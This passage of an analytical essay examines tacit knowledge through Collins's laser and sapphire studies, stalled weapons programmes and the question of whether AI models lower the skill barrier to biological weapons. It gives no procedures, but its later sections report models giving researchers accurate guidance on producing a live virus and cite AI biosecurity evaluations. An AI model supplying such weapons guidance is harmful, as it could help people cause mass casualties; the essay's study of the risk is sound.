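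No adviser can do the repetition for her. Roy and Park's patients needed an explanation to get started each day, but they became smoother with the tools by using them. Some of the improvement also depends on time away from the task. *Neurophysiological Basis of Sleep's Function on Memory and Cognition* reviews evidence that sleep between sessions benefits motor learning, including learning simple finger sequences.

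A trained person has already done much of the necessary repetition on other tasks. She can do many steps of an unfamiliar procedure without thinking and has to practise only the rest. The same instructions may therefore be enough for her but leave a novice with weeks of work.

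## Which practical knowledge can be written down?

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, argued that people know more than they can tell. Most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but can't say how we recognise it. Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge* (1958) introduced the idea that scientists also rely on such tacit knowledge, and sociologists have since used this idea to explain why one laboratory may fail to repeat another's work even with a full written report.

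The term "tacit knowledge" also covers things that people could easily put into words, so we need to distinguish the different kinds to see what a text could pass on.

### Weak, somatic and communal knowledge

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an essay for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, set out a division into three kinds:

- Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down, or even has written down, but that usually stays unstated or is hard to find.
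- Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily experience that is difficult to convey.
- Communal tacit knowledge lies in the way people combine their expertise, so no single member of a team holds all of it.

Suppose a technician in a school laboratory is diluting food dye for a class. She measures the liquid with a pipette, which draws up and releases a set volume using a thumb-operated plunger. She knows that one of the laboratory's pipettes delivers slightly too much. This is weak tacit knowledge, and she could pass it on by labelling the pipette.

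Her instructions may also tell her to "pipette gently". Olvera uses this example in *Tacit Knowledge* to show what a written procedure leaves out. Experienced workers use somatic knowledge to adjust the pressure of the thumb, much as a guitarist does when pressing a string. The technician could add "press slowly" to the instructions, but a beginner would still have to practise to find out how slowly.

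The dye also comes out right because three people together keep the equipment reliable. One checks the pipettes, another orders the parts, and the technician tells them both when a batch looks pale. Their knowledge is communal because each could describe her own share of the work, but none knows exactly how the others decide what to do. Jia and colleagues point out that some communal knowledge may also be weak or somatic, so the kinds overlap.

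A written description of somatic knowledge may be correct and complete and still not help a learner. Polanyi gave a rule for how sharply a cyclist must turn to stay upright, given her speed and how far she is leaning. The rule is correct, but nobody can calculate fast enough to ride by it.

How hard a skill is to write down also differs from how hard it is to learn. Olvera reports that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to learn pipetting, but a reader with laboratory experience commented on her essay that basic coordination is enough to pipette most solutions. Jia and colleagues prefer to rank skills by how long they take to learn, and place pipetting near the easy end.

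### Other ways of dividing it

The sociologist Harry Collins, who has studied tacit knowledge since the early 1970s, divides it into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Relational knowledge goes unstated because of the relations between people, as when one person keeps a secret or doesn't realise what another needs to hear. It corresponds closely to weak tacit knowledge. Somatic knowledge means much the same in both schemes. Collins and Evans describe it in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* as the embodied knowledge that scientists need to build or handle their equipment.

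Collins uses "collective knowledge" to mean knowledge that belongs to a whole society and that people absorb by living in it, such as how to use a language properly. Every competent speaker has it. Communal knowledge, which is easy to confuse with it, is divided among the members of a team, so no member has all of it.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes personal, communal and organisational "reservoirs" of knowledge, each holding something the others lack. She supports this with Soviet cases in which weapons plants could not work from written protocols alone. People build up personal knowledge over years of practice and may be unaware of parts of it. Communal knowledge tends to disappear when a team breaks up. Organisational knowledge lies in a workplace's habits of reasoning and in how the work is arranged.

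The three schemes would probably sort the dye task as follows.

| Part of the task | Weak, somatic or communal | Collins's kinds | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pipette delivers too much | Weak | Relational | Personal |
| How hard to press the plunger | Somatic | Somatic | Personal |
| How three people keep the equipment reliable | Communal | Mostly relational | Communal |
| A shared sense of which mistakes are worth reporting | No clear match | Collective | Organisational |

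In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's scheme, a personal reservoir includes both the knowledge that a pipette is faulty and the feel of its plunger, although only the first could be written on a label. The scheme is therefore more useful for judging what a group loses when somebody leaves, while the division into weak, somatic and communal knowledge is more useful for judging what a text could supply.

### The laser that nobody built from papers

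In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser. Engineers wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but the electric current then tended to arc through the gas instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins called "Origin", solved the problem by sending very short pulses across the laser instead of along it. Origin had a working device early in 1968, but the work was secret until 1970.

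Building the laser was a small project by the standards of physics. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. It was easy to tell whether a laboratory had learned the technique, because its laser either worked or didn't.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. By then much had been written about the laser. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports.

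The laboratories that succeeded had telephoned or visited a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Collins mapped twelve such transfers of knowledge, and in four of them someone had moved between laboratories for a long period. Every source had built a working laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had "all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed.

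Ordinary secrecy was part of the explanation. A member of Origin told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that its authors have done something, but never enough for others to do it. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors didn't learn what they didn't know to ask about.

In other cases the people with working lasers did not know which details mattered. Collins gave an example many years later, in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The laser needed a large, heavy capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. People working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, but this made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory saw a metal frame holding the capacitor up near the electrode, and built their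 own.

Laboratories also made the opposite mistake. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

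One sentence can state both details: the wire should be short, and the curve need not be exact. They are weak tacit knowledge, or became so once somebody had noticed them. So although Collins concluded that people do not pass on skills through the written word, much of his evidence concerns things that nobody had written down yet.

Collins did not claim that no laboratory could build the laser from publications, since one might even reinvent it without them. The early articles were mostly meant to establish who had been first, so they were a poor test of what a good article could do. By the time he wrote, a much fuller article had appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory was trying to follow it, but had begun by telephoning its authors to check the measurements. Collins did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed. He also admitted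 that a new, experimental field was probably unusually favourable to his argument.

### The sapphire that rang too briefly

Collins's second case came from research on gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. The detectors need mirrors made of a material that goes on ringing for a long time after it is struck. Physicists measure this with the quality factor, or Q:

Q = 2π × energy stored ÷ energy lost in each vibration

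A team led by Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University had claimed for about 20 years to have measured Qs of up to 4 × 10⁸ in sapphire at room temperature. Groups in the United States, Australia and Scotland tried to repeat this, but nobody outside Moscow got above about 5 × 10⁷ until the summer of 1999. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) is a study of the attempt at Glasgow University.

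In the experiment, physicists hang a small sapphire cylinder from a loop of thread in a vacuum, set it vibrating and watch the vibration die away. Energy also escapes through the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air, and these losses add up:

1/Q measured = 1/Q of the crystal + 1/Q of everything else

If the crystal has a Q of 4 × 10⁸ and the other losses alone would give 5.7 × 10⁷, the reading is about 5 × 10⁷. An excellent crystal on a slightly bad thread therefore looks mediocre. Errors rarely make the reading too high, so Western physicists had some reason to believe the Russian figures even while failing to match them.

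Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian physicist whom Collins called "Checkhov" then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left the group a piece of Russian sapphire, and they spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it without getting a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. They still trusted him, because they had seen how carefully he worked. He came back for another week in the summer of 1999, and after about 90 hours in the laboratory they measured a Q of over 10⁸. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

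Some of what they had learned from Checkhov was simple to state. He used fine silk thread where they had used steel piano wire. He hung the crystal on as short a thread as possible, and he made most of his trial runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the time spent pumping out air. A book by the Moscow group contained a diagram with a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken it for a sketch that wasn't to scale. Collins calls this "mismatched salience", meaning that the expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to hear and the learner doesn't know what to ask.

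How to grease the thread was harder to put into words. The Russians mentioned in their book that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but not how much to use. The crystal wobbled with too much grease, and the thread could stick and slip with too little. One of the Glasgow physicists judged the amount by looking at the band of grease left on the sapphire, and said he had "a feel for what's enough". Checkhov sometimes drew the thread across his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied him and found that only some people had suitable skin, so they began recording in their notebooks whose grease was on which thread.

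They also learned how long to persist. Before the visits, they tended to accept a Q if several runs in a morning gave the same value, whereas Checkhov would go on making tiny changes for days. Collins suggested that scientists could put much of this in their papers by reporting how many attempts the first success took and how many each success takes now. In his made-up example, the first success took about 165 runs over 17 months, and each new sample afterwards took around seven. A physicist similarly told him that starting a helium-neon laser takes so much patience that nobody would keep trying without knowing that it could work. The fact that it can work is easy to state, and knowing it affects how long people practise.

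The visits were not strictly necessary. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had matched the Russian results independently, using tungsten wire. The study also can't show which part of the visits made the difference, since Checkhov brought thread, crystals and confidence as well as technique, and the Glasgow group had been practising throughout. Everyone involved was a trained physicist, with much scientific background that a novice would lack. Collins thought the two groups shared so much of this background that the deepest kind of tacit knowledge, the kind people use in speaking their own language, played no part.

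What counts as tacit also changes over time. Collins describes how scientists come to understand a procedure better and write down what they once did without noticing, and how manufacturers build some of the skill into equipment. Revill and Jefferson argue that communications technology has already made some knowledge less tacit. Language models that turn experts' unstated judgement into instructions might extend this change.

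### What AI developers mean by "tacit knowledge"

Companies that test their models for dangerous biological knowledge use "tacit knowledge" more narrowly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) describes a multiple-choice test in which a "tacit knowledge" question is one that an outsider could answer only by tracking down whoever wrote the relevant papers or by knowing people in the field. Because every question has a written answer, the test measures only weak tacit knowledge. All the models OpenAI tested beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile among people with PhDs, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.

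A second test in the same document, TroubleshootingBench, is closer to laboratory work. Scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves that were not available online. For each procedure they wrote three questions that introduced a realistic mistake and described the failed result, and the model had to find the mistake without a list of options. Every model scored below 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs. OpenAI has released stronger models since then, so the human scores are now more informative than the model scores. Most of the experts answered fewer than two in five questions correctly about other people's procedures, which suggests that much of this knowledge is specific to those who have done that particular work, though some of the questions may just have been unclear.

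OpenAI also used 350 virology questions from SecureBio, and every model beat the human average of 40%. Some of the questions involve images, which can test whether a model recognises what an experienced worker would see. But whoever wrote the question has already chosen what to show, while a novice at the bench has to notice that something looks wrong before she can ask about it.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to analysts who reduce tacit knowledge to tips that an expert could put into words and then conclude that AI can overcome the barrier. Her objection applies to anyone who reads a high score on these tests as evidence of practical skill. The scores still matter, even though a model has no hands. The laser builders lost months because they lacked details that fit in a sentence, and a model that knew such details could have saved them much of that time. But an examiner can only ask about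 details that somebody has recognised as important, and in 1971 even the laboratories with working lasers had missed some important ones.

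## Why have weapons programmes stalled when the facts were available?

The laser builders and the Glasgow physicists worked in small groups with small budgets. Some weapons programmes had thousands of staff, government backing and detailed documents from people who had already succeeded, but still took years longer than their planners hoped. Social scientists who study these programmes often blame missing tacit knowledge. The best-documented cases are consistent with that explanation, but most are also consistent with others.

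### Stepnogorsk

During the Cold War, an institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon for a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, to produce. The plant's staff received samples of the bacterium and extensive protocols. But according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, they could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them and filled the gaps in their knowledge. Even with this help, adapting the process to the plant took three years of further experiments, apparently part of the five years it took to achieve production. The resulting weapon also differed from the Russian one. She writes that another plant similarly failed to produce a Soviet smallpox weapon from documents and samples without the weapon's designers there to help.

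Some of the delay at Stepnogorsk came from having to adapt the process to a new site, rather than from difficulty in passing on a skill. A written procedure records what worked in one place, with its own water, equipment and staff, and may fail in another. At first nobody, including the weapon's designers, knew how to make it at Stepnogorsk. The designers had to find out by experiment how to adjust the process before they could tell their hosts, in writing or in person.

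Lack of money or of the bacterium is an unlikely explanation, since a superpower was paying and had supplied the samples. The kind of knowledge the visitors brought is less clear. Some may have been skill that takes months of working together to learn. Some may have been details that fit in a sentence, like the length of the wire in Collins's laser, and a better document could have supplied any such details.

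Much of the evidence comes from people who took part in the programmes. ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, published a roundtable on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work in which reviewers particularly praised her interviews with participants in the Russian and American programmes. The interviews are valuable because much of the paperwork is secret, although people who spent years acquiring a skill may overrate its importance.

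### Knowledge as a property of organisations

In the article *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) and a later book of the same name, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley generalises from such cases. She argues that lack of expertise is the greatest barrier to making biological weapons. In her view, a programme's speed depends on how well it creates and passes on knowledge, which depends on how managers organise the work and whether people can talk to each other. A programme could therefore employ good scientists and still lack the expertise it needs.

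She also argues that analysts pay too much attention to the first stage, the design of a biological agent. Each later stage needs different skills, and a mistake there can undo earlier work. Both the American and the Soviet programmes sometimes had contamination problems they could not overcome. A large improvement at one stage may also raise the overall chance of success by much less. In a hypothetical project with five stages and an 80% chance of getting through each, the chance of getting through all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A tool that made one stage certain to succeed would raise this only to about 41%.

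After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that its weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. Vogel, in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, observed that the transfer of such skills to a new country was poorly understood, and proposed studying it with ideas from the sociology of technology transfer. If much of a programme's knowledge is communal, a single emigrant can take only part of it.

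A weapons programme that already has most of the skills it needs may gain a lot from hiring one person who has the missing skill. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by the historian Michael Dennis in the CIA's journal, says Iran apparently hired a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach one specialised technique.

### Aum Shinrikyo

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. It had also tried and failed to make biological weapons, although it was rich and had recruited university-trained scientists. Philipp Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological programme the most extensive that anybody has uncovered outside a government.

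*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) reconstructs the cult's weapons work from several years of research, including interviews with important members. Some of them were in prison or on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. A second edition in 2012 added more from insiders about the difficulties the cult had met.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, thought biological and chemical weapons required different kinds of knowledge. He said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas an appropriately trained person can follow a recipe in chemistry, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Seiichi Endo, who led the cult's biological work, had been a graduate student in virology, which doesn't necessarily prepare someone to grow bacteria. In a George Mason University podcast (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly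 says that even a thorough understanding of the civilian uses of biological agents does not easily turn into the expertise needed for a weapon.

The comparison is more useful than most because one organisation ran both programmes, with the same leader, source of money and need for secrecy. If bad management or secrecy alone had caused the biological failure, we would expect them to have ruined the chemical programme too. But the chemical programme also met serious difficulties, and different people ran each one. The cult's anthrax bacteria were also of a largely harmless strain, so the anthrax work would probably have failed even in skilled hands, though a more experienced team might have noticed the problem.

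According to Bleek, the cult kept trying despite repeated failures. But persistence may not have helped much, since the same missing skill or the wrong strain could have ruined every attempt.

*CBRN Annotated Bib*, a survey of the literature on terrorism with unconventional weapons, points out that people on both sides of the debate over whether terrorists will use such weapons cite Aum. Sceptics emphasise the group's difficulties, but it did carry out a chemical attack.

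### Can the world forget how to build the bomb?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons could largely be uninvented, contrary to the common view, because only the written knowledge of how to make them will always exist. Skills decay when people stop using them, and a designer's judgement is lost if she retires without training a successor. If all work on nuclear weapons stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, a country that wanted them again would have to reinvent much of what it needed, even if it still had the old documents.

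*Knowing Machines* contains a fuller version of the argument, which MacKenzie also wrote with Graham Spinardi. It begins with the American wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, where the physicists understood the basic idea of the bomb and much of the relevant physics by early 1943. The physicist Eugene Wigner even warned Edward Teller against joining because he thought the job would be too easy once the nuclear material was available. The first plan for the laboratory was for about 40 people. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, partly because it had also started purifying plutonium, but also because the practical engineering was much harder than the physicists had expected.

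This shows that the physics wasn't enough. As MacKenzie admits, the rest wasn't necessarily tacit, because some of what the physicists lacked may have been in metallurgy and engineering textbooks.

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted their computer programs only approximated an explosion. They relied on judgement developed by working with experienced colleagues and seeing test results. Dennis writes that the laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War.

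Many of these designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress how much they learned from testing. But the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban didn't deny that judgement mattered. The computer specialists might have wanted to argue that their programs were adequate, but they didn't.

A three-year pause in American nuclear testing from 1958 gave some idea of what a longer gap might do. Designers came to trust their computer programs more, especially as some senior colleagues left. When testing resumed, one explosion showed that they had severely underestimated an effect of ageing on the weapons. This suggests overconfidence more than forgotten skill, because nobody had properly understood the effect before the pause.

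Countries that tried to copy an atomic bomb still took years to build one. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy at Los Alamos, passed on a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts that the Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war, yet its own bomb took five years and ended up with a different design. China reportedly gave Pakistan a proven design, which Pakistan took several years to master. One American official compared having the design to having a cookbook, which doesn't guarantee a good cake on the first try.

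All three countries eventually succeeded, so Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower". It makes early failures more likely and a programme longer and more expensive, but usually doesn't stop a country with enough time and money. The effect also varies with the task. Tacit knowledge may matter less in going from atomic to hydrogen bombs, since three of the four countries that did so after the United States took less time than it had.

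The idea that the world could lose this skill has influenced later work on disarmament. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse, along with changes in institutions, materials and the meaning people attach to the weapons. Nobody has tested the original claim, because no country has stopped weapons work for two generations and then tried to restart it.

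### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designed American nuclear weapons, asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design one using only unclassified literature. Officials worried about how easily another, unspecified country, the "Nth country", could get the bomb. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, began the work, and Robert Selden joined them in 1965 (National Security Archive, 2025).

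Participants in the Nth Country Experiment could ask the laboratory's staff for calculations and experiments, but had to write down every request so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. Staff were not allowed to volunteer information. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, compare this with a New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the driver is heading the wrong way.

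The laboratory had expected the experiment to last a year. It lasted about three, and the participants worked part-time for much of it. They put in about three person-years of effort, almost half of it on reports. In 1967 Livermore's experts judged that the design would have worked, producing an explosion about the size of the one at Hiroshima.

The Nth Country Experiment is strong evidence that capable people can produce a sound bomb design on paper from open literature, but its rules excluded engineering, fabrication and the production of nuclear material. In *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein objects to headlines that said the physicists had built a bomb, because they had built nothing. The participants were also in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and James Frank, the weapons designer who presented the experiment to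 officials, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. The participants had advantages over the wartime scientists too, including two decades of published research and the knowledge that such a bomb was possible.

All of this is compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim about production. But they also argued that design depends on tacit knowledge, and the experiment counts against that, because three people who had never worked with a weapons designer produced a design that designers accepted. MacKenzie concedes that most of the people he and Spinardi interviewed knew only sophisticated weapons, so their experience may not apply to simpler ones. A designer's judgement may matter more for making a weapon smaller or more efficient than for a first attempt.

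A favourable expert opinion is weaker evidence than a successful test. When Livermore was new in the 1950s, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet Dennis reports that their first two test weapons failed. One didn't knock down the tower that held it. The designs were unfamiliar, so the comparison isn't exact, but the designers must have thought they were good enough to test.

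### Other explanations

Each of the troubled programmes had important resources, and each also had problems that could have delayed it without any lack of skill.

| Programme | What it had | What else may have delayed it |
|---|---|---|
| Stepnogorsk | Protocols, samples and state funding | Incomplete documents, different local conditions |
| Aum's biological work | Money and trained scientists | Harmless bacteria, secrecy, poor organisation |
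| Soviet atomic bomb | A detailed description of the American design | Building a nuclear industry after a devastating war |
| British atomic bomb | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | Scarce material and staff, changes to the design |
| Iraqi atomic bomb | Money, published research and imported equipment | An air raid on its reactor, trouble producing material |

A lack of nuclear material is the most obvious alternative explanation in the nuclear cases. The National Security Archive calls access to this material the most significant barrier to the spread of the bomb. Almost every country had to produce the material while it designed the weapon, so, as MacKenzie says, nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Iraq's programme began in the mid-1970s and had not succeeded by 1991. International inspectors later examined it in unusual detail and found a shortage of skilled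 staff, which supports the argument about tacit knowledge. But Iraq had not produced enough material for a bomb either, so it could not have built one even with better designers.

Pakistan may be the best case for separating knowing how from knowing that. Dennis cites press reports that China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough material for two bombs in 1982. He thinks this did little to speed up the programme, because Pakistan's scientists still had to learn how to build a weapon. If the reports are accurate, neither a missing blueprint nor a lack of material for a first bomb explains the delay.

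Secrecy slows weapons programmes partly by limiting their staff's skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people in a covert programme can't share what they know as freely, so they learn more slowly. But secrecy also causes delays that would hold up even the most experienced staff. She reports that the Iraqi, Soviet and Aum programmes responded to the threat of inspections or police action by pausing work, moving equipment or destroying documents.

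Bad management can also stall a programme. A manager who keeps teams apart can prevent them from acquiring skill, but one who can't get money or staff may delay a programme whose members already have plenty. Dennis attributes much of the American success to General Leslie Groves, who had managed the construction of the Pentagon before he took over the bomb project. In Britain, other parts of the state were reluctant to release skilled people to the country's own bomb project. That project was in one sense short of skill, but Britain had the people and chose to use them elsewhere.

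A programme may also take a long time because its leaders want more than a working weapon. The British changed their design because they thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a fully assembled bomb. MacKenzie notes that every well-documented programme since 1945 seems to have treated its first bomb as a step towards a more advanced arsenal. Even in the Nth Country Experiment, the physicists chose the harder of the two established designs, partly because it was more interesting. Two Livermore reviewers said that a real government might have cared more about quick results.

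The length of a programme is therefore a poor measure of how hard it would be to make the simplest working weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out a crude short cut, and South Africa's programme took one to some extent. MacKenzie knew of nobody who had tried to build a bomb by a truly low-skill route, so we can't tell from the historical record whether such a route would work.

### What a few known cases can tell us

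A single failure is weak evidence for any one of these explanations over the others, because failure is likely under all of them. Suppose a programme without the right skills fails 90% of the time, and a skilled but badly managed one fails 80% of the time. One failure then multiplies the odds of missing skill over bad management by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Even five independent failures would multiply them by about 1.8, which is not much if we had no strong opinion to begin with.

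Details within a case are more informative. At Stepnogorsk, the documents had not been enough, and progress came after people arrived. Aum's two programmes had the same leadership but different results. Pakistan reportedly had a design and material but still needed years. Each comparison rules out one or two rival explanations, and together they make a fairly good case that missing practical knowledge slowed these programmes. None of them shows how much of the delay this gap caused, or whether a good remote adviser could have supplied the knowledge.

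There are also very few cases. Bleek counts only two known attempts outside governments to make and spread biological weapons of this kind. One was Aum's, and the other was the anthrax letters posted to American media and politicians in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was an experienced scientist at a US Army laboratory, though others have disputed this. If the FBI was right, a trained person succeeded where Aum's less experienced members failed, which fits the argument about skill. But the Army scientist would also have had a proper laboratory and dangerous bacteria.

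Five failures would be too few to show that groups without experienced specialists rarely succeed. If five such groups had tried and all had failed, the true chance of success could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate all five would fail about one time in twenty.

Researchers also see an unrepresentative sample of programmes. They usually learn the details of a secret programme after something has gone wrong for it. Inspectors entered Iraq after it lost a war, and researchers interviewed Aum's members after their arrest. Researchers might miss a small group that made a biological weapon and never used it, which would make the skill barrier look higher than it is. They would also miss groups that gave up after a few weeks, which would make it look lower. We don't know which omission is larger. This is less of a problem for nuclear programmes because test explosions are hard to hide,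 although a country can build a bomb without testing it.

The absence of attacks is difficult to interpret. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior American figures predicted in the years after Aum that terrorists would cause mass casualties with an unconventional weapon within five or ten years. No such attack followed in that time. Lack of skill may be one reason, but it's also possible that few groups wanted to try, and we can't learn from a group that never tried whether it could have succeeded.

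## Is the skill barrier weaker than this history suggests?

Most of the programmes that stalled belonged to states or to one rich cult, and many were meant to produce far more than a crude weapon. Some biosecurity researchers think analysts have taken too much comfort from these cases. In their view, an untrained person could look up or teach himself more of the practical knowledge than the history implies.

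### Brent and McKelvey's argument

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that, as of late 2024, a US national commission on biotechnology had concluded that AI models did not meaningfully increase the risk of biological weapons beyond existing sources of information. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, disagreed. They released the paper in June, and the final version came out in December as *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They think safety assessments underestimate the danger because they wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. Their argument has three main premises:

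- In 2011 a Norwegian with no scientific training completed complex chemical work by himself.
- People have documented difficult biological procedures, which shows that text can convey them.
- Language models can supply such text.

They conclude that no one should rely on inexperience as a barrier, and that models already on the market can guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

The Norwegian was Anders Breivik, a far-right extremist who built the bomb he set off in Oslo. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia review of the paper, describes how Brent and McKelvey use his case in a chapter about him. He learned from online sources, but written instructions were not enough. He had to choose between alternatives to suit his circumstances and repeatedly solve problems he had not expected. Brent and McKelvey claim that his work was easily more complex than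 the laboratory handling of cells and animal viruses.

In dialogues with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), Brent and McKelvey asked for guidance on producing a live virus in the laboratory. They judged the answers accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says more cautiously that general-purpose AI can provide "some kinds" of tacit knowledge.

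### What one success can show

Breivik's case shows that an untrained person can do complex technical work from written sources. But most people who stress tacit knowledge claim only that such successes are rare, and to test that we would need to know how many people tried. If only one untrained person in a thousand would succeed and 500 tried, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. A bombing becomes world news, while people who give up usually leave no record, so the skill barrier looks lower than it is.

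Many of the details also come from Breivik's own account, which he wrote partly to instruct his followers. His bomb worked, but he may have exaggerated how difficult it was to make.

Breivik's case is much better support for the narrower claim that a determined person can acquire practical skill without a teacher. He did rely on tacit knowledge, which he acquired by troubleshooting, much as the Glasgow physicists learned from weeks of trying different threads. The case therefore gives no reason to doubt that a learner needs practice.

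His case is also poor evidence about AI, because he didn't have any. If the internet was enough for somebody that persistent in 2011, a language model might have saved him time without changing the outcome. Models would make more difference to people who would otherwise have given up. Brent and McKelvey argue that models enlarge the pool of people who could carry out complicated biological work, but the story of one man who didn't give up doesn't show whether they are right.

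### Chemistry and living material

Even if Breivik's work was more complex than growing cells, it may not have been harder to learn. Difficulty depends partly on whether mistakes are small and easy to see or stay hidden and get worse, so a task with many steps can be easier to learn than a short one.

Olvera points out that contamination of one part in a million is usually negligible in chemistry, whereas a single stray bacterium can overwhelm a culture within hours. Unlike an ordinary chemical impurity, a bacterium multiplies, and one that divides every half hour would have almost 17 million descendants after twelve hours. Aum Shinrikyo's greater success with chemical weapons than with biological ones fits this contrast, though its use of a harmless anthrax strain is another explanation.

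Growth can also make mistakes with living material easier to fix. A baker who has nearly killed her sourdough starter can often revive it by feeding it for a few days, but she can't rescue a burnt loaf. Jia and colleagues, the SecureBio scientists who call the tacit knowledge barrier a myth, say that many laboratory protocols tolerate a fair amount of error. Whether biology is harder than chemistry thus depends on the task, and Breivik's success is little evidence of which biological tasks tolerate mistakes. An untrained person who had taught himself difficult biology would have been a much better example. Jia and colleagues mention teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home, which is closer, although that work is presumably much easier than what Brent and McKelvey have in mind.

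### From a description to a result

Much practical knowledge can be written down, including some that people call tacit, such as the length of the wire in Collins's laser. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, Brent and McKelvey divide tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and suggest that a model might be able to give guidance on each.

But an accurate description may not help a learner, as with Polanyi's rule for cyclists. Brent and McKelvey must therefore also assume that a reader can turn the description into working skill with the time and practice available. Their dialogues tested the quality of the guidance but not whether a novice could follow it.

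Virologists have made a similar objection. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports the demonstration along with a comment from Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. The article adds that a textbook alone can't teach someone to work out why an experiment failed, but that language models are starting to help with this.

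The guidance also may not have been good for the people who would need it most. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed novices' conversations with mid-2025 models during a laboratory trial. These models were newer than the ones Brent and McKelvey used, and the tasks were related, yet the models often gave wrong advice. They did much worse when the questions were poor. This may explain why the two results differ, since novices, unlike specialists, may ask vague questions and be unable to check the answers. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so the premise about models is probably better supported now than when Brent and McKelvey defended it.

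### SecureBio's scale

Jia and colleagues argued in October 2026 that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty, so people imagine one high barrier where there are several of different heights. They therefore sort the skills by how long they take to learn, rather than relying on a single case.

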